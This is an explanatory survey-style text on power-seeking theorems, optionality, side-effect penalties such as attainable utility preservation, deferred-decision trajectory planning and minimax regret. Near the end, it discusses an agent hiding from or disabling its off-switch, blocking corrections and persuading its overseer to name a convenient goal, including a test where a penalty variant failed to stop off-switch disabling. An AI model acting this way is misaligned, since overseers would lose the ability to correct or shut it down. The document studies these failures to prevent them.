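In the five-place building, the hub is as near as X and just as easy to enter. Suppose instead that entering the hub reduces the agent's return by a fixed amount. With γ = 0.9 and uniform rewards, most goals still favour the hub if the reduction is below about 2.7. Above that, most goals favour the agent locking itself in X immediately, even though the hub still offers four possible final places and X offers only one.

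### Objections to counting goals

Gallow is sceptical of the argument that AI agents will seek power by default, but he agrees that randomly drawn desires favour choices that leave more choices later. In one of his examples, an agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If it chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, only one of its possible plans is to take the first prize, while many begin with waiting. If it decides afresh each day, it compares the first prize with the best of the later ones. Either way, it will probably wait on the first day. With five prizes and no discounting, it does so in four cases out of five, as in the building example.

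Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing allows for more choices later, so he concludes that an agent with randomly drawn desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

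This depends on treating survival after one round and survival after two as separate outcomes with unrelated values. If the agent cared only about whether it lived, it would play only if it preferred to die, which would be half the time if its desires were drawn at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar problem about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem must then either accept that designers could prevent dangerous behaviour by giving agents a Dreamland, or reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states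 are all much the same. The reply seems right, but it means that we can't predict what agents will do from the number of states alone.

The five-place building has the same problem. If builders divide X into 20 booths and we draw a separate reward for each, a very patient agent goes into X in 20 cases out of 24. If all the booths give the same reward, it goes there in one case out of five, as before. The proportion depends on how many outcomes the agent values independently, which a map of the building doesn't show.

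Thorstad also argues that facts about rearranged goals reveal little about any particular agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, 18 make a crime the best choice. But his upbringing and capacity to learn made some of these assignments far more likely than others, so the count doesn't mean he was lucky not to become a criminal. Adding more possible crimes would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but would hardly make him more likely to commit one.

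Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward. But they add that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theory, describes the result as a regularity across goals and doesn't advise readers on when to seek power.

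If goals aren't equally likely, the counts may have little to do with how agents behave. Suppose designers make X the best place with probability 0.6. A very patient agent then goes into X 60% of the time, even if the hub has a thousand rooms. Whether designers can do this reliably depends on how they specify and train agents, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Real agents are also rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many other decision-making procedures whose targets can change with their parameters. It also shows that a larger proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. The argument therefore depends less on optimality, but this doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because we would still need to know which settings training is likely to produce.

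### Why symmetry can't always rank options

Tarsney (2025) takes a position between these views in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but objects that existing theorems make specific assumptions about goals and environments, such as that an agent adds up rewards over time. He uses decision trees whose final outcomes can have any values, and represents ignorance by a *symmetric* distribution over goals, in which any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of those values.

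Even then, he concludes, we can't always rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goals. For example, an agent might be able to either choose between rooms A and B or jump into a chute that drops it into C, D or E at random.

| Possible goals | Goals that favour choosing A or B | Goals that favour the chute | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room gives 1 and the others 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
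| One room gives 0 and the others 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Both sets of goals are symmetric, but most goals in the first set favour the chute, while most in the second favour choosing between A and B. In the first set, three of the five possible good rooms are at the bottom of the chute, so three goals favour jumping even though the agent will probably land in the wrong room. In the second set, the agent can always get a reward of 1 by choosing between A and B, while the chute may drop it into the one bad room.

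Tarsney expects power to predict behaviour better when agents have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In the limiting case, where one option lets an agent choose any outcome with certainty, no other option can be better, whatever the agent's goal. But in most choices between states with more or fewer options, each state gives access to some outcomes that the other doesn't, so this argument doesn't apply.

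### Options as a means and as an end

An agent that only wants reward values options as a means of getting it. It goes to the hub because it expects to find a better place from there, and it gives up the other options when it gets to that place. An agent that gets an optionality bonus or maximises empowerment values options for their own sake.

The difference in return can be large. The table shows averages over all goals in the five-place building, with γ = 0.9 and rewards uniform between 0 and 1.

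| Policy | Average return | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Do whatever is best for each goal | 8.09 | 0 |
| Always go to the hub, then to the best place available | 7.70 | 0.39 |
| Always go to the hub and stay there | 5.00 | 3.09 |
| Always lock oneself in X | 5.00 | 3.09 |

Going to the hub and using its options is worth 2.7 more than entering X. This is about the highest fee that most goals would justify. Going there but never using the options is worth no more on average than being locked in X from the start.

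A small optionality bonus need not reduce the return by much. Suppose an agent is already in the hub and gets a bonus of β for each of the hub's 2 bits at every step it stays. It leaves only if the best room gives at least 2β more per step than the hub. Without a bonus, it leaves 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, it leaves 55% of the time and loses an average of 0.2 in return, because it stays only when no room is much better than the hub. At β = 0.5, it never leaves and loses an average of 3.

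An observer who sees an agent go to the hub can't tell whether it values options as a means or as an end, because both motives favour the same first move. A better test is to show the agent a room that gives more reward than the hub and see whether it goes in.

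## How long should an agent wait before committing to a goal?

In the dam example, the news came on a fixed date, so the government only had to decide whether to wait for it. Usually the date is uncertain, or the news arrives in pieces, and then the agent also has to decide when to stop waiting. How long it should wait depends mainly on how soon it can expect to learn something and how good its guess already is.

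### A goal that somebody reveals later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, by Alexander Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli, describes a game between a person who knows the true goal and an assistant that initially knows only how likely each goal is. The assistant acts on its own until some step t, when the person tells it the goal truthfully and in full (*delayed goal revelation*). One of the paper's examples is an Uber driver with no passenger, who benefits from waiting where many likely customers are easy to reach.

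Once the assistant knows the goal, it follows the best policy for that goal. Theorem 2.7 of the paper concerns what it should do before then. It splits the expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ to turn it into a reward per step, into two parts:

(1 − γ) × average of [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(s_t)] + average of [γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t)].

Here R̄ is again the average of the possible rewards, and s_t is the agent's state when it learns the goal. Until then, the agent knows no more about the goal than one that will never learn it, so only average rewards matter in the first part. The second part contains POWER because the agent knows the goal from then on.

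Suppose A, B and C are equally likely to be the right room, and somebody tells the agent which one it is at step 5. The theorem assigns rewards to states, so the agent gets 0.2 for starting in the hub whatever it does.

| Policy until the announcement | Part from average reward | Part from POWER | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hub | 0.094 | 0.531 | 0.625 |
| Enter a room at once | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.320 |

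An agent that enters a room earns more on average before the announcement than one that waits in the hub. But its POWER is then only 1/3, compared with 1 in the hub, so it earns much less afterwards. The later the announcement, the smaller this loss. When every state has the same average reward, only POWER matters. For example, if the hub gave 1/3 per step instead of 0.2, waiting would lose nothing on average, and any chance of an announcement would justify it.

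### A constant chance of news

Now suppose the date is unknown, and after each step there is a probability p that somebody names the room. An agent that stays in the hub gets 0.2, and then it either learns the answer and enters the right room, for a return of 10, or is back where it started. If W is the return from waiting until it is told,

W = 0.2 + 0.9[10p + (1 − p)W],

which gives

W = (0.2 + 9p)/(0.1 + 0.9p).

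Guessing returns 3.33, so waiting is better if p is above about 0.022. At p = 0.1, waiting returns 5.79 and has an informed regret of 4.21, compared with 6.67 for guessing. No policy can avoid the 4.21, because the agent can't make the news arrive sooner. The remaining 2.46 of the regret from guessing is ordinary regret, which the agent could have avoided by waiting.

Theorem 2.9 extends this calculation to any environment with finitely many states and actions. An agent that can't observe something relevant, such as its own goal, faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process, and such problems are very hard to solve in general. With a constant p, however, the agent can find the best way to behave while it waits by solving an ordinary MDP with the reward

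R′(s) = (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s)

and the discount rate (1 − p)γ, where V̄(s) is the best return from s, averaged over the possible goals. The reward for a state therefore combines what the agent earns there if no news comes with what it could go on to earn if news does come. The discount rate is lower because the waiting may end at any step. In the hub with p = 0.1, R′ is 1.10 in the hub and 0.63 in a room, so the agent stays. Collecting 1.10 per step at a discount rate of 0.81 adds up to 1.10/0.19 = 5.79, the same figure as before.

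An ordinary MDP has a best policy that depends only on the current state, so the time the agent has already waited makes no difference. If waiting is right at the first step, it is still right after a hundred steps without an announcement. The paper justifies using a constant chance p of an announcement at each step because this assumes the least when a designer knows only the average time until the announcement.

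Uncertainty about when an announcement will come can make it worth waiting for. If the agent knew that the announcement would come after exactly t steps, waiting would return 2 + 8 × 0.9^t, which is more than the 3.33 from guessing only if t is at most 17. When p is 2.2%, the announcement takes 45 steps on average, but waiting is still as good as guessing. This is because the announcement might come early, and with discounting, an early announcement adds more to the return than one that is late by the same number of steps takes away.

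For a more patient agent, waiting is better than guessing at lower values of p. At γ = 0.99, p only has to be above 0.2%, so waiting can be worthwhile even when the average delay is almost 500 steps.

### A better guess and an unreliable informant

The threshold rises quickly if the agent has a favourite. Let q be the probability that A is right, and suppose that neither of the other rooms is more likely. Entering A at once returns 10q on average. The return from waiting is the same as before, because an agent that is eventually told the answer doesn't need a guess. Waiting is therefore better if

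p > (q − 0.2)/(9(1 − q)).

| Probability that A is right | Return from entering A | Chance of news per step that justifies waiting | Longest justified wait for a certain date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 2.2% | 17 steps |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.7% | 9 steps |
| 0.7 | 7 | 18.5% | 4 steps |
| 0.9 | 9 | 77.8% | 1 step |

At p = 0.1, an agent should commit as soon as it is more than about 58% sure of a room. Above 92%, it should commit even if it is certain to hear the answer after one more step, because an agent that waits a step and learns the answer gets a reward of only 9.2.

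The rule that past waiting doesn't matter depends on knowing p. Suppose the three rooms are again equally likely, and there is an even chance that nobody knows the answer. If somebody does, they name the room with probability 0.1 after each step. Every silent step makes it less likely that anybody knows. The chance of hearing the answer after the next step starts at 5%, and after 12 silent steps it has fallen to about 2.2%, low enough that the agent should give up and guess. Waiting up to 12 steps returns 3.99 on average, compared with 3.89 for waiting indefinitely and 3.33 for guessing at once.

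This probably describes most real waiting better than a constant p does. Someone who puts off a career in the hope of discovering a vocation doesn't know whether they ever will, and each year without one is some evidence that they won't.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli developed a formal standard for judging methods that limit an agent's side effects. They applied it to *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) designed in *Conservative Agency* for agents that may have been given the wrong reward. In that paper, designers repeatedly give an agent a reward, see what it does and correct the reward. The agent should have low regret over all these rounds, measured by the correct reward. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can easily fix the mistake, but if it breaks expensive equipment,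 correcting the reward won't undo the damage.

An AUP agent has a main reward R and a list of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return it would get for auxiliary goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, as a fraction of the total, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

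In the hub example, suppose each of the three auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 per step in a different room. An agent that stays in the hub for a step could still get 9 for any of these goals. If it enters A, it gets 10 for one goal and 0 for the other two. The changes add up to 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, and dividing by 27, the total for staying, gives a penalty of 0.70λ. This penalty applies only once, on entering, whereas an optionality bonus like the one described earlier applies at every step. If the agent's main reward is 1 per step in A, it enters at once unless λ is above 11.4.

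Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids two problems. If the agent compared the world with its starting state, it would be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compared the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it might undo the good it had done. *Conservative Agency* gives the example of a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal, which could save the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away to reduce the penalty.

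The delayed-revelation game leads to a similar formula. Under a constant p, the agent does best by maximising

R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p)) × [V̄(s∅) − V̄(s)],

where s∅ is the state it would be in if it had followed a policy of inaction. The weight is now the odds of hearing the goal after the next step. A room's average reward is 0.133 higher than the hub's, but the average best return from it is 5.87 lower, so the penalty outweighs the gain when the odds are above 0.0227. This is again a p of 2.2%. A designer who knows roughly when corrections will come therefore has some basis for choosing a weight. But this penalty applies at every step and depends on the net loss of ability, while AUP charges for each action and counts gains as well. The paper doesn't show that AUP solves the game.

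### A test with the goal revealed at step 10

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in two small grid worlds. In Options, the quickest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it can't be moved again. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's route, and the agent can bump into them. The plain agent maximised only the reward for being at the goal, while the AUP agent also had a penalty based on 20 randomly generated auxiliary goals.

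After ten steps, the researchers assigned a "true" goal that neither agent had seen in training. An agent's score was the reward it had earned under that goal during the ten steps, plus the best return available from the state it had reached. For scale, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 250 when γ = 0.996.

| True goal | Options: AUP score minus plain agent's | Damage: AUP score minus plain agent's |
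|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random goals, average | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random goals, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

In Options, the AUP agent scored higher for 780 of the 1,000 random goals. In Damage it did so for only 493, which is no better than chance, and the researchers say they don't know why. The large advantages in the third row are roughly what an agent gains by avoiding a penalty of 2 per step forever, which is worth 500. AUP's inventors designed it to pass these tests, so that result was expected. The last row is more informative. An agent that had avoided the side effect lost little when somebody turned out to want it, because the agent could still cause it after step 10.

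The test leaves some doubt about why AUP worked. The researchers also tried the formula without the absolute value, which penalized the agent for gaining ability and rewarded it for losing ability. That is the opposite of what the game calls for, but the agent behaved identically before the announcement. The researchers compared AUP only with an agent that ignored other goals, not with the best possible policy for the game, so the scores don't show how much return AUP still gave up.

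*Conservative Agency* reports that as few as five random auxiliary goals prevented side effects, although none of those goals was about side effects. Its explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal is usually correlated with the ability to achieve others. For example, a crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many plans. The hub has no such correlation, because entering A helps with one goal and rules out all the others.

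### Evidence that arrives gradually

So far the agent has learned everything from a single announcement. An agent that gathers evidence a little at a time can stop at any point, and each new piece of evidence usually tells it less than the last. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study an agent on a line between two rewards. It knows that the reward at one end is worth K. At set times, it gets a noisy measurement of the reward at the other end. It can change direction whenever it likes, until it takes one of the rewards and the process ends. Its return is

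reward taken − ∫ (d + cu²) dt,

where u is its speed, c is the cost of effort and d is the cost of each unit of time. Waiting is expensive here because of d, not because of discounting.

Let σ be the typical size of a measurement error. After j measurements, the agent's estimate μ is their average, with a variance of σ²/j. One more measurement lets the agent choose between K and a better estimate, so the gain from it is

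average of max(new μ, K) − max(μ, K).

This gain is largest when the two rewards look equally good, where it equals σ/√(2πj(j + 1)), or 0.14 for the second measurement if σ = 0.5. If the estimate is 0.5 above or below K, the gain is only 0.013, because a second measurement would rarely change which reward looks better. As with the unreliable survey of the dam, information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If waiting for the second measurement lowers the agent's net reward by 0.05, and we ignore any reward lost by moving and any later measurements, the agent should wait when the rewards look equally good and choose immediately when the estimate is 0.5 from K.

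Wang and colleagues computed the best policies for this model and for a second one, in which the agent's position changes nonlinearly. They compared agents that expected a second measurement with agents that acted on the first alone. In both models, expecting a second measurement delayed the choice most when the rewards were close in value relative to the noise and the penalty for waiting was small. Wang and colleagues note that monkeys, bumblebees and mice also take longer to choose between similar alternatives.

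The agent can move while it waits. In one example, K is 1, and after two measurements the agent estimates the uncertain reward at 0.85. It starts moving towards the known reward but doesn't take it until after the third measurement. If the estimate is 1.90 instead, it takes the uncertain reward before the third measurement. The agent's confidence in its estimate also affects how it moves. When a second measurement leaves the estimate unchanged at 1.10, the agent still changes its speed, because further evidence is now less likely to change its choice.

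### When to stop measuring

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of measurements that can be worth waiting for. Let τ be the time between measurements and C the most it could cost the agent to go to whichever reward currently looks better. If the agent commits now, it gets at least max(μ, K) − C. If it waits for another measurement, it pays at least dτ. Even if it could then take either reward without moving, its return would be at most

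max(μ, K) + σ/√(2πj(j + 1)) − dτ.

Waiting therefore can't be better once

σ/√(2πj(j + 1)) ≤ dτ − C.

The left-hand side falls as j increases, so if the condition holds for one measurement, it holds for all later ones.

In the worked example, d is 0.05, τ is 1 and σ is 0.5. The agent has to travel at most 0.2, which costs at most 0.0253 at the best speed when c = 0.08. The right-hand side is then 0.0247. The possible gain from one more measurement is 0.0267 after seven measurements and 0.0235 after eight, so the agent never needs more than eight. The best policy will often stop sooner.

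The result requires dτ to be larger than C, so that waiting for one measurement costs more than going to a reward. If we reduce d to 0.02 in the same example, the limit rises from 8 measurements to 50. At 0.0128 or below, dτ is no longer larger than C, and the theorem gives no limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases where waiting costs least, which are also the cases where waiting is most attractive. The proof also requires evenly spaced measurements with the same amount of noise, and movement that doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

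### Moving closer to see better

People and animals usually see things better from nearby. In another version of the model, Wang and colleagues let the typical error fall steadily from 0.4 at the known reward to 0.1 at the uncertain one, so where the agent goes affects what it learns.

In one example, two agents choose between a known reward and an uncertain one, and the first measurement suggests that the uncertain reward is slightly worse. An agent whose measurements are equally noisy everywhere starts moving towards the known reward. An agent that sees better from nearby moves towards the uncertain reward despite its lower estimate. The second measurement then raises both agents' estimates of the uncertain reward to just above the value of the known one. The agent that moved closer to the uncertain reward takes it, while the other takes the known reward because the improvement is too small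 to justify turning back.

An observer can't always infer what an agent prefers from the direction it moves, because the agent may be going to collect a reward or to check whether the reward is worth collecting.

### Keeping several targets within reach

Engineers often need a vehicle to keep its options open without knowing what information it will get or when. In *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization*, Elango, Sarsılmaz and Açıkmeşe (2025) give the example of a spacecraft landing on Mars. It has only a rough map of the ground and can't tell which landing sites are safe until it gets close. Signals take too long for anyone on Earth to steer it. If it heads for one site too early and detects boulders there, it may no longer be able to reach another.

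Their method plans a path to each possible target and makes these paths coincide for as long as possible. The shared part is the *trunk*, and each place where a path to a target leaves it is a *branch point*, the last moment at which the vehicle can still choose that target. The planner maximises

|J₁| + |J₂| + … + |J_N|,

where |J_k| is the number of targets still within reach at step k. This is a count of reachable states, but it includes only states that somebody might want, so adding useless places doesn't raise it. Elango and his co-authors prove that maximising this sum is equivalent to minimising the number of steps for which the other paths are separate from the path the vehicle follows. They also prove that, in the best plan, the set of reachable targets only ever shrinks, which gives the paths the shape of a tree.

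Without a limit, such a planner might use all the vehicle's fuel to delay the decision, so the method caps the total cost of the path to each target. In one example, a small drone has four possible targets about 50 metres away and just under ten seconds to reach one of them. *HALO* (2023), which adapts the method to landing on unknown ground, sets each cap relative to the best path to that target alone. This limits regret, because it restricts how much worse the vehicle can do than one that knew its target from the start. *HALO* also looks for new landing sites as old ones drop out, so that a minimum number are always available.

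In the hub, we could similarly tell the agent to wait as long as it can without losing more than 2. It would then wait two steps and lose 1.52, by the earlier formula for the loss from delay. With p = 0.1 and three equally likely rooms, waiting two steps and then guessing returns 4.18, which is better than guessing at once but much worse than the 5.79 from waiting until it is told. If the agent will learn nothing by waiting, the same two steps reduce the return from 3.33 to 3.08. The planner would choose the same wait in both cases, because the method doesn't account for how likely new information is. The method can therefore be used when nobody can estimate that probability, but somebody has to judge separately whether the delay is worthwhile.

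### Deferral without information

Simulations in *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (Siahkali, Hou and Gupta, 2026) show that delay can achieve little by itself. Siahkali, Hou and Gupta point out that earlier deferral planners implicitly assume the vehicle will learn its target whatever path it takes. But a drone searching for a survivor among several heat signatures learns more if it flies near them. They therefore add a term to the planner's objective that draws the shared part of the path towards the more likely targets.

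A simulated drone had four possible targets and noisy sensors that worked better at close range. It could measure only one target per step, and it updated its plan as it flew. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| Planner | Step at which the drone had to choose | Identified the right target | Reached the right target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral only | 14.8 | 33% | 33% |
| Deferral, plus a penalty on squared distance | 14.7 | 58% | 53% |
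| Deferral, plus a penalty based on sensor noise | 7.9 | 38% | 45% |

With four targets, a drone that guessed at the start would be right 25% of the time. The planner that only deferred the choice did so for almost 15 of the 20 steps, but was right only a third of the time. Another planner deferred the choice for as long and did much better, because it used the time to get closer to the targets.

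The planner in the last row gathered more information than the other two, by the researchers' measure, but it had to choose at about step 8. They conclude that this left too little time for the evidence to show which target was right. Their theory suggests that none of the drones had much information to base a choice on. They prove that the chance of picking a wrong target falls exponentially as information accumulates. With three wrong targets, however, the proof guarantees a chance below 10% only once their information measure reaches about 13.6, and the planner that gathered the most averaged about 4.

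The researchers also tested a method that makes fewer assumptions about the sensor noise. With that method, the share of runs in which the drone reached the right target rose from 53% to 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 runs each. The gain of 20 percentage points in the first test is more convincing.

### Can the agent influence the news?

These models make different assumptions about where information comes from.

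| Model | When information arrives | Effect of the agent's actions on it | Effect of the agent's actions on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed goal revelation | All at once, at a random time | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues | In pieces, at set times | None, or better measurements from nearby | None |
| Elango and colleagues | Not modelled | None | None |
| Siahkali and colleagues | In pieces, at every step | Better measurements from nearby | None |

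It may be worth giving up some reward to learn the answer sooner. Suppose the agent can leave its place in the hub to look for somebody who knows the answer, giving up 0.2 per step but raising p from 0.1 to 0.2. Its return rises from 5.79 to 6.43, although it now earns nothing while it waits. The agent can also delay the answer by accident. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent that wanders too far away may be hard to reach when its designers want to correct it. If a second hub had the same three doors but was so remote that p was only 0.01, waiting there would return 2.66, which is worse than guessing. The second hub's POWER would still be 1, so an agent that looked only at POWER couldn't tell the two hubs apart.

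The agent may also block the news. An agent that accepts that it doesn't know its goal has no reason to do this in the hub, since without news its best return falls from 5.79 to 3.33. But an agent that treats a provisional goal as certain expects to gain nothing from a correction. If it is sure that A is right, it enters A at once, and nobody can redirect it afterwards.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. *Conservative Agency* gives the example of a robot whose designers are about to switch it off. Hiding would greatly increase the robot's ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. Penalising every change does, but only if the agent looks far enough ahead. A version of AUP that compared only single steps failed a test in which the agent had two steps to disable its off-switch. Doing nothing at the first step still left time to disable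 the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty was based on a difference of 1 when the real difference was 250. The paper proposes simulating several steps of doing nothing and comparing the results at the end.

None of the four models lets the agent change the goal. Suppose the agent could spend one step persuading the person to name room A. If the right room is whichever one the person names, this returns 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, far more than the 5.79 from waiting without influencing the person. If the right room is the one the person would have named without interference, it returns 0.2 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 3.2, which is worse than guessing at the start.

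## What does holding back cost when there are no probabilities to go by?

An agent can calculate how long to wait only if it has some idea how likely each goal is and how soon it will learn more. Often nobody can supply those probabilities, but the agent can still compare the reward from each policy with the reward it could have earned if it had known the true goal from the start. It can then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

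### Renting or buying

Computer scientists often introduce this kind of problem with a skier who doesn't know how many days of skiing lie ahead. Renting skis costs 1 per day and buying them costs 10. The skier can't resell the skis, so buying is irreversible and renting keeps the choice open. A skier who knew the season would last D days would rent throughout if D was below 10 and buy on the first day if it was above 10, so the lowest cost in hindsight is the smaller of D and 10.

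Suppose the skier rents at first and plans to buy on the morning of day k. If the season lasts that long, the skier pays k − 1 in rent plus 10 for the skis, or k + 9 in total. Regret is greatest if the season ends that evening. For any k up to 10, the best choice in hindsight would have cost k, so the regret is (k + 9) − k = 9. Each extra day of renting up to then adds 1 to both the total and the hindsight cost. After day 10 the hindsight cost stays at 10, so each further day of renting raises the worst regret by 1.

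The result is different if the skier divides the two costs instead of subtracting one from the other. For k up to 10, the worst ratio is (k + 9)/k = 1 + 9/k, which falls with every day of renting.

| Day of purchase | Largest bill | Hindsight cost | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
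| 20 | 29 | 10 | 19 | 2.9 |

How long a skier should rent before buying depends on how the skier measures the loss. Renting for nine days and buying on day 10 gives the lowest worst-case ratio, but a skier who wants the lowest worst-case regret has no reason to prefer buying on day 10 to buying on day 1.

The skier can do better by choosing the day at random. Let p_k be the probability of buying on day k. If the season lasts until day D instead of ending the day before, the expected bill rises by 10p_D for a purchase that day, plus the probability that the skier buys later than day D and so pays rent. To keep the expected bill at the same multiple r of the hindsight cost for every D up to 10, this increase has to equal r each day. It does if each day's probability is 10/9 of the previous day's, which gives

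r = 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 1.54.

As the price rises relative to the rent, r approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

A skier who minimises the worst expected difference also randomises, but buys earlier than one who minimises the worst expected ratio. The best policy for the difference has a regret of 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49. It buys on day 4.5 on average, compared with day 6.4 for the ratio policy, and its probability of buying on the first day is 0.39 rather than 0.06.

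No policy can improve on either figure. If the season ends with probability 0.1 after each day, every policy, including never buying, costs 10 on average. The hindsight cost averages 6.51, so the difference is 3.49 and the ratio is 1.54. If the skier knew that the daily chance of the season ending was above 10%, renting forever would be best, and if it was below 10%, buying at once would be best.

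### How the menu changes the choice

Without probabilities, an agent can't average its return over the possible goals, so ordinary regret has no definite value. This section therefore uses informed regret, except where an author uses another benchmark. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

A simpler rule is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case return. In the hub, this means staying forever for a return of 2, because any room might give 0. Staying would still be the choice under this rule if the right room gave a million per step. Rigter and colleagues point out that planning for the worst return often produces policies that do badly in most possible situations. Minimax regret also counts what the agent gives up by being cautious.

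However, minimizing the largest possible regret can make a choice depend on alternatives that the agent rejects. Suppose one of A, B and C is the right room, nobody will ever say which, and the agent can't choose at random. If only door A is open, staying has a regret of 8 if A is right. Entering A has a regret of 2 if A is wrong, because the agent could have had 2 by staying, so the agent enters A. If door B is also open, entering A has a regret of 10 if B is right. Staying still has a regret of at most 8, so the agent stays.

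| Open doors | Worst regret from staying | Worst regret from entering A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | Enter A |
| A and B | 8 | 10 | Stay |
| A, B and C | 8 | 10 | Stay |

Opening B gives the agent no information about A, and the agent doesn't go through B, but it now stays in the hub. An agent that maximised expected return with fixed probabilities couldn't change its mind like this, because if entering A was better than staying before B opened, it would still be better afterwards. Under minimax regret, the agent judges A against a higher standard once B is open. Letting the agent randomise removes the hesitation in this example, because picking one of three doors at random has an expected regret of 6.67 whichever room is right.

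### Opportunities already given up

As an agent makes a series of choices, fewer plans remain open to it. It then has to decide whether to keep measuring its regret against plans it can no longer follow. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show that this decision can determine whether the agent carries out its own plan.

Their example is a student with an exam in two days. With numbers that fit their conditions, each day of play is worth 4. If the exam is hard, studying both days earns her 10 for beating her classmates, and never studying loses her 7. If it is easy, studying doesn't affect her result.

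| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Play both days | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

The plan with the smallest worst regret is to play today and study tomorrow, so she plays. The next day, if she compares only her two remaining options, studying has a worst regret of 4, if the exam is easy, and playing has a worst regret of 3, if it is hard, so she plays again. She learned nothing overnight, but she ends up following the plan that had the highest worst regret of the three at the start.

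The reversal happens because she has stopped comparing herself with someone who studied on both days. If she keeps that plan on her menu, the worst regrets on the second day are still 6 for studying and 9 for playing, so she studies. Halpern and Leung prove that someone who minimises regret against an unchanging menu, and learns nothing new, never has a reason to abandon the original plan.

They also discuss a *sophisticated* person, who foresees such reversals and ignores plans that she won't carry out. Our student would realise that she won't study tomorrow if she plays today, so she must choose between studying on both days, with a worst regret of 8, and never studying, with a worst regret of 9. She starts studying today, giving up the first day's play because she can't rely on herself to commit later.

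Some decision theorists object that forgone plans should have no influence, because two people with the same beliefs and the same remaining options should choose alike. Halpern and Leung reply that people do think about forgone plans, as when someone considering a new job thinks about careers they could have had. They also show that someone who ignores forgone plans can't always choose consistently. Two problems can look identical after the first step even though their best original plans require different second steps, and someone who ignores the past has to take the same second step in both.

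Even if every plan stays on the menu, reversals can still occur when the person learns something along the way. Preventing them requires the set of probability distributions she considers possible to satisfy a version of a condition called *rectangularity*. Halpern and Leung acknowledge that beliefs often fail such conditions in practice. Somebody who maximises expected return and correctly updates a single probability distribution doesn't have this problem.

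### Planning against the worst case over several steps

Minimax regret is also hard to compute when one unknown fact affects several steps. Rigter and colleagues imagine an opponent who picks the true model of the world from a list of candidates to maximize the planner's regret. If the planner's uncertainty about each action is independent of its uncertainty about the others, letting the opponent choose again at every step makes no difference. The planner can then find an exact solution by working backwards, using the gaps at each step that add up to regret.

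In medical treatment, the patient's biology stays the same throughout. If the opponent could choose that biology again at every step, a doctor would have to guard against someone who responds to a drug like one patient on Monday and like another on Tuesday. The resulting plan might be too cautious, but finding the exact solution for an opponent who chooses only once is intractable. As a compromise, Rigter and colleagues make the opponent keep its choice for n steps. A larger n describes the uncertainty more accurately but requires more computation.

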